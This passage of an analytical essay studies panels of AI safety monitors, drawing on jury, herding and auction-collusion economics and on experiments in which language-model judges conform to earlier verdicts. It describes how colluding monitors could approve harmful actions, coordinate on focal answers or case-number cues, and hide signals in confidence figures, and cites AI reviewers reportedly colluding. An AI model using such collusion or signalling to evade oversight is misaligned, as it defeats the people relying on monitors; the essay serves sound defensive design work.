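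The result needs two options and voters with equally good information, and AI panels often break both conditions. If a panel can allow an action, block it or pause it for a human, a voter can be pivotal in more than one way, and earlier votes show which way is likely. Monitors from different developers will also differ in quality, so it helps to know who voted "unsafe" as well as how many did. Copies of one model come closer to meeting the second condition, and Dekel and Piccione allow voters' evidence to be correlated as long as the voters are interchangeable.

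A monitor that is given a case file and asked "Is this action safe?" has no reason to consider whether its vote will be pivotal, and its prompt may not mention how the votes are counted. It resembles the judge in the cascade model more than a strategic voter. Training that rewarded monitors for the panel's final decision could make them more strategic.

The best order of voting depends on the voters' motives. Bikhchandani and colleagues would put the weakest judge first. Dekel and Piccione find that better-informed voters should go first in some cases where voters share a goal and differ only in how well informed they are, but they can construct exceptions and don't expect a general rule.

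### When a sealed vote departs from the evidence

Sealing verdicts stops a monitor from copying others, but does not ensure that it votes on its own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, jurors vote simultaneously and must be unanimous to convict. Voting honestly on one's own evidence is never an equilibrium, and the unanimity rule leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than many other voting rules.

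The same problem could arise on a cautious panel, where the database request goes through only if all three monitors answer "safe". Suppose A's impression is "unsafe". A's vote matters only if B and C both answer "safe". If they vote honestly, two of the three impressions are "safe", so the request is safe with probability 70%. If A considers both kinds of error equally bad, it should answer "safe". When all three reason this way, each withholds its own warning because it assumes the others would have given theirs.

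The effect grows with the size of the panel. If all nine monitors must approve an action, a lone doubter has to assume that the other eight found nothing wrong. The odds that the action is safe are then (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1, so honest voting is an equilibrium only if approving a harmful action is at least 377 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Under majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium when both errors are equally bad and the action is equally likely beforehand to be safe or harmful.

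This again assumes that the monitors know the counting rule and reason about it. A company can make such reasoning less likely by asking each monitor only what the evidence shows and keeping the counting rule in the orchestrator. That would not prevent this reasoning in a monitor that had learned the rule during training.

### Judges who want to look good

A judge may also care about its reputation. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore their private information and copy other managers' investments. This wastes information, but it can be rational for a manager who worries about how the job market will judge her. In the paper's model, good managers tend to receive similar information, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that, except in special cases, managers can herd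 to protect their reputations even if good managers' information is no more similar than bad managers' information.

A seal would prevent those managers from seeing what an earlier manager did, but a judge can also guess what the others will say. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled forecasters who publish at the same time, and compared those who want to seem well informed with those who compete in a contest. Both kinds have reasons to shade their reports even though they cannot see anyone else's.

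A calculation shows how a reward for agreement could corrupt a sealed panel. Suppose that 90% of flagged actions are harmless and that each monitor's impression is right 70% of the time. The company tells monitors to answer "unsafe" whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10%. After an "unsafe" impression, the chance of harm is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%,

so the monitor should answer "unsafe". After a "safe" impression the chance is under 5%, so it should answer "safe". A monitor that follows instructions therefore always reports its impression.

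Suppose that a monitor earns a reward for matching another monitor that follows the instructions. Even after an "unsafe" impression, it expects the other to answer "safe" with probability 0.79 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.3, or about 62%, so it earns more by answering "safe". If every monitor does this, the panel approves everything and each monitor collects its reward every time, even though none of them sees another's verdict before answering.

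Rewarding accuracy instead of agreement helps, but it may not be enough. In Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment with people, evaluators judged how well informed each reporter was by comparing the report with the true outcome. Reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always tell the truth. If nearly all flagged actions are harmless, there is little uncertainty, so the setting is unfavourable for honest reports.

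An AI monitor has no career to protect, but a developer can accidentally give it the same incentive to herd by training it to agree with the panel or by replacing monitors that dissent too often. It is safer to score monitors on cases whose correct answer the company already knows, and to penalise a missed harm more heavily than a false alarm.

### What a panel loses by not talking

Most of the models above allow judges to exchange only votes. Real juries talk before they vote, and this can solve the problem that Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds communication to their model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. With either addition, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule. Once jurors have shared their evidence, a juror no longer has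 to infer what the others know from her vote being pivotal.

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) conclude more broadly that a wide range of voting rules allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes if jurors can deliberate before they vote. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested the effect of deliberation in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Different voting rules produced clearly different decisions when participants could not talk, much as the theory predicted. Discussion reduced those differences and improved the groups' decisions.

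Sharing evidence works less well when members want different things. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) cites Coughlan's finding that, in the classical jury model, full sharing followed by honest voting is impossible if members might still disagree after hearing all the evidence. The paper's own model changes how members' pieces of information relate to one another, which makes full sharing and honest voting possible in many such cases. Monitors that one company has given the same instructions should have little to disagree about. But if a supplier's monitor favours approval and an insurer's favours blocking, each has a reason to withhold evidence. An untrusted monitor may even use the discussion to mislead the others.

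When monitors are honest, keeping them from communicating can cause more errors than a cascade would. Suppose a harmful request has one telltale detail, such as an account created that morning. Each of three monitors has a 40% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, and otherwise answers "safe". A sealed majority vote blocks the request only if at least two notice, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%. If a monitor that notices can point the detail out, and the others can check it, one is enough, and the chance of blocking the request rises to 1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

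The company could get the same 78% from sealed votes by letting a single "unsafe" verdict block the action, but this would cause more false alarms. If each monitor independently objects to 10% of harmless actions, the single-objection rule blocks 27% of them, compared with 2.8% under majority rule. Discussion can avoid many of these false alarms because the other monitors can examine an objection and reject it.

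Dekel and Piccione give an example in which even bare votes can carry such a warning. Three voters decide by majority, and each receives a good, middling or bad signal. A bad signal proves that the proposal should fail. If one voter goes first and votes no only on a bad signal, the other two know to reject the proposal when they see a no vote. This arrangement produces better decisions than any equilibrium of simultaneous voting.

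A panel can keep most of both benefits by sealing the first verdicts, revealing them all at once with their reasons, and then letting the monitors discuss the case and vote again. Monitors may still herd in the second vote, but the first verdicts stay on record, and the company can require a human to review the case whenever a warning from the first vote is missing from the second.

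## Collusion models: what secret reports can and cannot stop

The herding models mostly assume monitors that try to judge correctly. Colluding monitors have another goal, such as getting a harmful request approved, and they can coordinate in four ways. Monitor C can wait for monitor A's verdict and match it. A and C can make an agreement before the case arrives. They can settle on the same answer without any contact because it is the obvious one. Over many cases, each can punish the other for voting honestly.

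Sealing verdicts fully prevents only one form of collusion, in which a monitor waits to see its partner's verdict before giving its own. Its effect on other forms depends largely on what a monitor would gain by betraying its partner. Economists have studied this question closely in auctions.

### Waiting for a partner's verdict

Suppose A and C both want the database request to pass, B will vote "unsafe", and two "safe" verdicts are enough. If C alone calls a harmful request safe, it stands out and the company may replace it. Say C values a successful approval at 1, standing out alone at −4, and voting "unsafe" at 0.

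If C can read A's verdict first, it runs no risk, since it votes "safe" only when A has already done so. Under a seal, C has to estimate the probability p that A will vote "safe". Joining in pays only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4,

which means that p must exceed 80%. The seal has turned a certainty into a bet. That may put off a monitor that knows little about its partner, but a copy of A's own model, reading the same case file, might predict A's verdict well enough to take the bet.

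### Why sealed bids break some bidding rings

Sealing verdicts cannot prevent an agreement made beforehand, but it can make the agreement harder to keep. The best-known example of this is the bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions, where everyone hears the price rise, but not in first-price sealed auctions, where the highest bidder pays what she bid.

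Suppose three bidders value a painting at €60, €50 and €30, and agree that only the first will bid. In an ascending auction, the first bidder hears at once if the second breaks the agreement, and can keep bidding up to €60. The second could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her, so she has no reason to try.

In a first-price sealed auction, the first bidder profits from the ring only by bidding low, say €1. The second bidder can then secretly bid €2, win, and gain €48. The first finds out too late to respond. To protect herself, she would have to bid about €50, roughly what the painting would have cost her without a ring.

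*Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren, 2020) tested this reasoning on 144 students in groups of three. The software told each group which member should win and asked the other two to stay out, but did not enforce this. At least one of the two entered anyway in 92% of the sealed auctions and 68% of the ascending ones. The price averaged 98% of the second-highest value in the sealed auctions and 58% in the ascending ones.

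The advantage of sealed bids is less clear when bidders have more ways to cooperate. Hinloopen and colleagues review three earlier experiments in which bidders could talk, offer bribes or pay one another, and none found the expected difference between auction formats. In one, bidders who could transfer money after the auction often kept prices very low even though bids were sealed.

Secrecy alone does not break a bidding ring. In a second-price sealed auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The ring's chosen winner can therefore bid the full €60 that the item is worth to her without paying €60, and a member who cheats has nothing to gain. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) proved that if a ring can only recommend bids to its members, it can eliminate competition among them in this auction but not in a first-price one. A ring that controls its members'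 bids can do so in both. Similarly, sealing the verdicts on a panel would not stop a single supplier that secretly controls two of the three monitors.

Open and sealed auctions differ again when a ring member cheats by bidding under a second identity that the ring does not recognise. In many rings only the winner pays the others, so a member who wins this way avoids the payment. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009) shows that a ring can defend itself in an ascending auction that displays bidder identities, because its members can keep bidding as long as an unrecognised bidder is competing, which removes the cheat's profit. In a second-price sealed auction they cannot react in time, so hiding who has registered can prevent this kind of ring from achieving its best outcome.

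All these results assume that a colluding member can gain by cheating on the others. A monitor gains nothing by doing so unless the company rewards it. If the only goal of both A and C is to get the request passed, voting "safe" gives each the best chance of that, and sealing the verdicts does almost nothing to stop them.

### How the reveal can help colluders

A ring that meets again can punish a cheat later if it finds out who cheated. Stigler treated detecting cheats as the central problem of collusion in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). A firm that secretly breaks a price agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so the agreement lasts only if the other firms can detect secret price cuts. He therefore called sealed bids, opened in public with every bidder's name and price, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". He predicted that collusion would work better against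 buyers who fully and correctly report the prices firms offer them.

Detection must lead to some penalty. *Techniques for Protecting against Collusion in Sealed Bid Markets* (1986) lists retaliatory price cuts, refusals to cooperate in other matters and tougher marketing competition.

A simple model shows how much the published record can matter. Two firms each earn 5 per tender from a price agreement. A firm that cheats earns 8, but nothing from the tender after its partner finds out. Let δ be the probability that there will be another tender, and d the probability that the partner detects each act of cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 5/(1 − δ), and cheating until caught is worth 8/(1 − δ(1 − d)). The firms keep the agreement if

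δ ≥ 3/(3 + 5d).

With a public record, d is 1 and the agreement holds if the chance of another tender is at least 37.5%. If the buyer hides the bids and the partner detects only one act of cheating in ten, that chance must be at least 86%. But if the firms are 99% sure to meet again, the agreement can hold even with a detection rate below 1%. Hiding the record therefore does little against partners who expect to work together for a long time. Marshall and Marx (2009) expect secrecy to be most effective against rings whose membership keeps changing, which suggests that a company should vary which monitors it groups together.

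Making every bid public does not guarantee that a bidding ring will hold. Hinloopen and colleagues also ran their experiment with groups that stayed together and saw every bid after each round. The rings broke down as often as before, in 92% of the sealed auctions and 68% of the ascending ones. However, each format had only nine groups, and the students could not talk.

Publishing only the panel's decision, without names, can still reveal how individual monitors voted. If a panel of three needs two "safe" verdicts to allow a request and A voted "safe", A can infer from a block that both of the others voted "unsafe", and so that C broke their agreement. On a panel of five that needs three "safe" verdicts, a block would not prove that C did so, since the other three monitors could have outvoted the pair.

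A monitor also needs a memory to punish anyone. A model that begins each case in a fresh context has no record of how C voted yesterday, unless the company puts old verdicts in its prompt or trains it on them. A supplier does remember, though, and can change its monitor's instructions.

The verdicts themselves can carry messages. Marshall and Marx (2009) recall that bidders in American spectrum auctions used the last three digits of large bids to signal to one another. A monitor could use its confidence figure in the same way, with 71% meaning one thing and 72% another. A company that lets monitors see past verdicts should round these figures heavily or leave them out.

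### Settling on the obvious answer

Monitors can also coordinate without an agreement or a shared history. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Two strangers who have to meet in New York but cannot contact each other might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. On a panel where most flagged actions turn out to be harmless, "safe" is an obvious candidate for a focal point.

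A focal point becomes dangerous when monitors are rewarded for agreeing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes output agreement, a scheme that scores a judge by how often her answers match another judge's. Suppose that A and C earn one point each whenever their sealed verdicts match. After reading a case, both have the impression that it is "safe" 40% of the time and "unsafe" 30% of the time. In the other 30%, their impressions differ, and each is equally likely to be the one that thinks "safe". The average reward per monitor is then as follows.

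| | C reports its impression | C always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| A reports its impression | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| A always says "safe" | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A does best by being honest if C is honest, and by always saying "safe" if C always does. Both patterns are equilibria, with or without a seal, but always saying "safe" earns each monitor a higher reward and doesn't require reading the file.

### Removing the reward for empty agreement

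The scheme in the table is a simple form of peer prediction, which rewards judges by comparing their answers when nobody knows the correct ones. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a version designed to make judges put in effort as well, for tasks such as grading coursework and identifying abusive content. This version uses several cases at once, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains and extends it.

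In a panel, monitors A and C would both judge the database request. A would also judge a payment that C does not see, and C would judge a code change that A does not see. Each gains a point if their verdicts on the database request match, and loses a point if A's verdict on the payment matches C's verdict on the code change. The monitors must not know which case they share.

The subtraction removes the agreement that would occur anyway. In the example, each monitor has a "safe" impression 55% of the time, so honest verdicts on two unrelated cases match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Honest verdicts on the shared case match with probability 0.70, so honest monitors earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average. Monitors that always say "safe" match on both shared and unrelated cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

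Always saying "safe" no longer has an advantage over honesty, but it is still an equilibrium, because a monitor that becomes honest on its own also earns 0. If both monitors swap their answers, calling actions that look safe "unsafe" and actions that look unsafe "safe", they earn 0.195, the same as if both were honest. The score reflects whether their verdicts depend on the cases, but not what each verdict means.

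The method needs care when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a panel can answer "safe", "pause" or "unsafe". Leaning towards "pause" may raise a monitor's estimate of the chance that its partner will say "unsafe", and rewarding only identical answers could then encourage misreporting. Shnayder and colleagues found this kind of correlation between different grades on a large online course platform. Their alternative also rewards different answers that tend to occur together, and no equilibrium under it gives a higher reward than honest reporting.

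These guarantees cover only judges who care about nothing except the reward. Shnayder and colleagues exclude, for example, a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. The guarantees also don't cover an untrusted monitor whose goal is to get harmful requests approved, because it might accept a loss of 0.195 points to get one through.

### Shared cues and occasional checks

The method has a weakness even when judges do care only about the reward. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out that judges can usually see more than the thing they are supposed to assess. Students who grade one another's essays can notice length, formatting and spelling mistakes at a glance. If everyone grades by length, their grades will agree and vary from essay to essay, just as honest grades would.

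Monitors could use the case number to coordinate their verdicts. For example, A and C could both say "safe" when it is even and "unsafe" when it is odd. Their verdicts would then always match on the same case, and would match half the time when A's verdict on one case is compared with C's on an unrelated case.

| What both monitors do | Reward for plain agreement | Reward after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
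| Report their impressions | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Always say "safe" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swap "safe" and "unsafe" | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Follow the case number | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Following the case number now earns a monitor more than twice the reward of reading the file. Randomising the case numbers separately for each monitor would remove this cue, but the case file contains many others, such as the length of the log or the first word of the ticket.

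Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a method works without advance knowledge of how judges' impressions are related and rewards judges using only their own reports, there are situations in which every judge earns more by reporting an easily observed cue than by doing the work. This happens because nothing in the method distinguishes the two.

Their remedy is to compare a random share of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. The trusted report may contain errors, as long as it isn't biased. Suppose a company scores checked verdicts by the same subtraction, but against a human investigator instead of another monitor. If a careful monitor agrees with the investigator as often as it agreed with its partner, it earns 0.195 on a checked verdict. A monitor that follows the case number earns 0. If careful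 reading costs the monitor the equivalent of 0.02 points, it pays when the share p of checked verdicts satisfies

p × 0.195 > 0.02,

which is just over 10%. Multiplying the points by ten would reduce that to about 1%.

With such checks, honesty is the best choice whatever the other monitors do. Gao and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that adding peer prediction for the unchecked reports does not reduce the number of checks needed, and may increase it, for all the methods they examined. The checks would then have to outweigh the reward each monitor gets for agreeing with the group when the group bases its reports on some other cue.

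The argument assumes that monitors cannot tell which verdicts will be checked. Sealing helps because the company can wait until all the verdicts are in and then choose at random which cases to check. Planted test cases are riskier, since a capable model may recognise them and be honest only on those. A forged ticket can also fool a human investigator, and that mistake would penalise the monitors that saw through the forgery.

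### Paying one partner to betray the other

A company can also try to create the temptation to cheat fellow colluders that arises naturally in bidding rings. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed contracts for a client who pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares the results. The client cannot check the answer itself, but a trusted third party can recompute it for a fee. The providers may talk to each other freely, so the defence depends on incentives rather than secrecy.

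The following numbers satisfy the paper's conditions. The computation costs each provider 6, the client pays each provider 10, and each provider leaves a deposit of 40. If the results match, both providers are paid and get their deposits back. If they differ, the third party recomputes the answer for a fee of 25. A provider that was wrong loses its deposit, and an honest partner receives what remains of that deposit after the fee.

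Two providers earn 10 each if they send the same invented answer, but only 4 each if both are honest. However, a provider that expects the other to cheat can earn 10 − 6 + 15 = 19 by doing the work, and if it expects the other to be honest, cheating would cost it 40. Honesty is therefore better in either case, so neither provider can trust the other's promise to cheat.

A side deal undoes this. The first provider offers the second a bribe of 3, and each locks up a further 60, which it forfeits to the other if it doesn't send the agreed wrong answer. Betraying the partner now yields 19 − 60 = −41, so both keep the deal. The first provider earns 7 and the second 13.

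The client responds by rewarding whichever provider reports the deal first. The second provider waits until the first has signed, tells the client, and only then signs. It sends the agreed wrong answer to keep its side deposit, but privately gives the client the right one. The third party finds both official answers wrong, so both providers lose their 40, but the client compensates the second provider and adds a reward.

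| Outcome | First provider | Second provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both cheat, no side deal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First cheats, second is honest | −40 | 19 | −21 |
| Both cheat under the side deal | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Same, but the second informs the client | −43 | 22 | −21 |

The second provider prefers a payoff of 22 to one of 13, so it informs. The first provider can foresee this, so it never proposes the deal. Dong and colleagues prove that in the only equilibrium of the full game, both providers compute honestly. A false accusation is unprofitable because the accuser loses a deposit equal to the third party's fee.

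The contracts do not transfer easily to verdicts. They require a computation with one correct answer that is hard to guess, and they treat honest mistakes as cheating. Suppose two honest monitors each err independently on one case in five. They disagree on 32% of cases, and each disagreement costs one of them its deposit. With the figures above, an honest monitor would earn

0.64 × 4 + 0.16 × 19 − 0.16 × 46 + 0.04 × 4 = −1.6

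per case on average. Two monitors that always said "safe" would earn 10 each. A company would need much smaller penalties for single mistakes, and could reserve the large ones for a proven side deal.

### Would copies of one model betray each other?

Dong and colleagues assume that each provider thinks through every outcome and chooses what pays it best. That is a reasonable simplification for a firm, but a payoff can affect a language model only if the model responds to a promise in its prompt, or if the company uses the payoff to train or select its monitors. Training on rewards can change how a model judges. *PROVE* suggests this happened with AI reviewers, tracing their collusion to feedback that rewarded acceptance. But a model trained this way learns habits from its training cases, so if none of them involved a side deal, it may never have learned to report one.

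Copies of one model pose a further problem, because they may not have separate interests. Dong and colleagues model the two providers as rivals, which they consider more realistic than a single adversary that controls both. For two copies, the single adversary may be the better description. If training updates their shared weights on the sum of both copies' rewards, only the totals in the last column of the table matter. Those totals are 20 for cheating together, 8 for honesty and −21 for any betrayal. The informer's reward cannot make betrayal worthwhile, because it is smaller than the other copy's loss.

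Copies could reach the same result by reasoning. If both receive identical instructions and neither adds randomness, they will make the same choice. A copy that understands this can ignore the outcomes in which only one cheats, and cheating together gives each copy 10 instead of 4. The side deal gives the two copies different roles, so their choices could differ there, but this isn't guaranteed. Monitors from competing developers resemble the rival firms in the model more closely than copies do.

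Random checks do not require the copies to distrust each other. Suppose the client also sends a share p of matching answers to the third party and takes both deposits if they are wrong. Together, two cheating copies would then earn

20 × (1 − p) − 80 × p = 20 − 100p,

which is less than the 8 they would earn honestly once p exceeds 12%.

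## Experiments in which AI judges see earlier verdicts

The herding models assume that a judge gives an earlier verdict exactly the weight that Bayes' rule requires. To test how language models actually react, researchers have added other judges' answers or scores to their prompts. Most models move towards those answers or scores, but by very different amounts, depending largely on how well the model can check the answer itself.

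### An earlier score drawn at random

Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to mark 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and factual answers, five of each. Every model marked every text many times under three versions of the prompt. The first gave only the task, the text and the marking criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The texts never changed, so a judge that relied on the text alone would have given the same average mark under each prompt.

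The experiment produced 185,271 valid judgements. Seeing the earlier score lowered the average mark given by every model except Llama 3.1 8B, whose average barely changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing with no history in the prompt, it gave a 5 with 93% probability. With an earlier score in the prompt, it almost always gave a 4, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. If monitors react the same way, showing them only the word "unsafe" without the confidence figure would not protect them from the earlier verdict's influence. However, this result comes from a single text. The prompt with the score also contained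 the attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score. It also didn't test whether a high earlier score raises marks.

Code review, the task closest to monitoring, showed the weakest effect. Marks fell by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. This is mildly reassuring, but the result is based on five texts, and the models differed a good deal on them.

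A second experiment used labels instead of scores. A messaging company's software had sorted 441 messages into three classes, one of them for prohibited content, and people had then determined the correct class of each. GPT-4.1 classified the same messages, sometimes with a wrong earlier label in its prompt. For the 222 messages that the software had misclassified, the wrong label was the one the software had assigned. For the other 219, the researchers picked a wrong label at random.

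GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the software's 222 mistakes when it did not see them and 25 when it did, a 48% drop. It classified 167 of the other messages correctly when the prompt included no label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those (about 10%) when the prompt included that label.

### Telling a judge to ignore what it has read

A company might leave earlier verdicts visible and tell its monitors to disregard them. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested such a warning, and also a request to reason step by step, on one summary marked by GPT-4.1. Neither reduced the effect of showing the judge an earlier score and attempt number, which lowered the summary's mark by 0.43 points under ordinary instructions, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

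The warning worked better on the company's messages. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the correct class.

| Instructions | Software was wrong, no label shown | Software was wrong, wrong label shown | Software was right, no label shown | Software was right, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
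| Disregard earlier labels | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The warning prevented the loss of accuracy on messages the software had got right, but only part of the loss on those it had got wrong. Under all three instructions, GPT-4.1 did at least as well without the label as with it. A company that relied on a warning would have to test it on each model and task. Withholding the label avoids the need for such tests, because the judge then cannot be influenced by it.

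Other attempts to make models more independent have had similar trouble. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) told GPT-4o mini "Please be stubborn" before showing it the answers of four other agents. It changed its answer on factual questions 55% of the time, the same rate as without the instruction. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked models to double-check their answers. In one test, the other agents answered correctly in earlier rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer. With the request to double-check, Llama 3 70B abandoned 22.8% of its correct answers, down from 44.4%, but Qwen2 72B abandoned 45.0%, up from 30.5%.

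### What a judge loses by not looking

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed their judges only uninformative scores and wrong labels. A real monitor's verdict is often right, and another monitor that never sees it loses a chance to correct a mistake. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how models respond to both right and wrong group answers. They had 23 open models answer questions alone and then again after reading that several other models agreed on an answer. Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when the group is wrong, and receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when the group is right.

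The researchers tested five prompts that were meant to reduce conformity and asked for an immediate answer. Whenever a prompt clearly raised resistance, it also lowered receptivity. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance by 7.9 points on general-knowledge questions but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Such prompts seem to make a model less likely to change its answer, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

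Step-by-step reasoning avoided the other methods' trade-off on subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, raising both resistance (by 7.2 points) and receptivity (by 9.6). On harder science questions and obscure facts, it had the same trade-off as the others.

In these terms, a sealed first vote has complete resistance and no receptivity. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the other judges are right and how models respond to good and bad advice. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured such responses in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. Four open models answered a question, then answered it again after reading statements from six invented people. A classifier estimated how strongly the new answer supported a particular wrong claim. On questions about popular misconceptions, the average estimate was 14.2% when the model answered again without reading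 any statements, 32.6% after six wrong statements and 9.0% after six right ones.

Wrong advice therefore did 18.4 points of harm, and right advice did 5.2 points of good. If the group is right with probability p, showing its answer helps on this measure only if

p × 5.2 > (1 − p) × 18.4,

which means that p must exceed 78%. The real threshold may be lower, because right advice can also correct mistakes other than the one the classifier looked for.

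Guerra and colleagues then gave each revised answer to AI judges, once alone and once with the six statements. The answer's wording was the same both times, but the statements changed the ratings. Mistral 7B tended to rate answers higher when the statements were right and lower when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite. Because the direction varied between judges, an operator could not correct for the effect by adjusting every score by the same amount, and averaging over all the judges could hide it.

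Exchanging answers can also help. Cho and colleagues ran groups of five GPT-4o mini agents on difficult factual questions and counted a group as right only if all five gave the correct answer. When the agents read one another's answers in a random format, 18% of the groups were right. This rose to 29% when the agents also gave reasons, claimed graduate degrees and saw the answers they disagreed with first. But 23% of groups were right when the agents reasoned step by step without seeing one another's answers, so part of the gain probably came from writing out the reasons. Sealed monitors can get that part of the gain too if each one reasons before giving its verdict.

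### Why the results disagree

In some experiments models rarely adopt a group's wrong answer, while in others they usually do. Researchers usually compare these results with the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time.

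Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted this experiment for twelve open models and nine tasks, including a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly alone, then showed the model the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time, well below the human rate.

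Hussain and Nielbo found much higher rates with a similar method. A unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers to general-knowledge questions, 54.8% on graduate-level science and 71.0% on short questions about obscure facts. Lucky guesses account for some of these reversals, since a model has little basis for keeping a guess. But a unanimous group still overturned 14.7% of the general-knowledge answers and 34.4% of the graduate-level science answers that a model had kept when one participant contradicted it.

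Differences in task difficulty explain much of the disagreement between these figures. Across the 57 subjects in Hussain and Nielbo's general-knowledge test, the models gave way less in subjects they knew better, with a correlation of −0.92. Soffer and colleagues found the same tendency within individual models. A model might almost never follow the group on a task it had mastered, but follow it more than 60% of the time on one it had not. Neither study found a clear effect of model size itself, although larger models can solve more tasks.

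Whether the group's answer is plausible also matters. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models: two versions of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a version of Gemini 4. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred and how strongly. It then chose among four words, first alone and later after reading that other participants had all picked a word it preferred less.

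When that word was one the model sometimes produced, its share of the model's choices rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. When it was a word of similar meaning that the model had never produced, its share rose by 30 points with ten participants. The share did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single peer. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer the model considered least likely.

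Even the newest models therefore conform readily when two answers are both reasonable. In the sentence experiment, several words fitted the gap, so following the group was not a mistake. But a monitor that follows the group to its second choice on a flagged action may give the wrong verdict.

A typical flagged action is probably towards the difficult end of this range. The panel sees it because a simple rule could not settle it, and both "safe" and "unsafe" are usually plausible. Monitors also have no answer key. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, four open judges gave correct answers an average score of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. When the researchers supplied the correct answer for comparison, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A monitor that is this unreliable at separating good from bad without an answer key has little basis for rejecting another monitor's verdict.

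Other features of monitoring make conformity less likely. An agent's log contains facts that a monitor can look up, such as when the agent created an account. The weak effect on code review fits this explanation, though five texts are too few to confirm it. A company can also let its monitors reason at length, which cut the conformity rate in Soffer and colleagues' tests from 13.3% to 6.7%. A visible verdict therefore probably does the most harm when the decision depends on something a monitor cannot settle from the log, such as what the agent intended.

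### Who gives the verdict, and how many agree

In the database example, monitor B deferred to monitor A partly because A was 90% confident. The experiments offer only limited support for A's confidence having this effect. Hussain and Nielbo found that a group overturned fewer correct general-knowledge answers when it stated its wrong answer with great certainty (18.6%) than when it stated it plainly (22.8%). Giving a short reason raised the figure slightly, to 24.9%. Their study did not test numerical confidence. The reading judge's own confidence has a clearer effect. Cho and colleagues found that agents changed their answers most often when they had been unsure of them, which suggests that B's 60% confidence would matter more than A's 90%.

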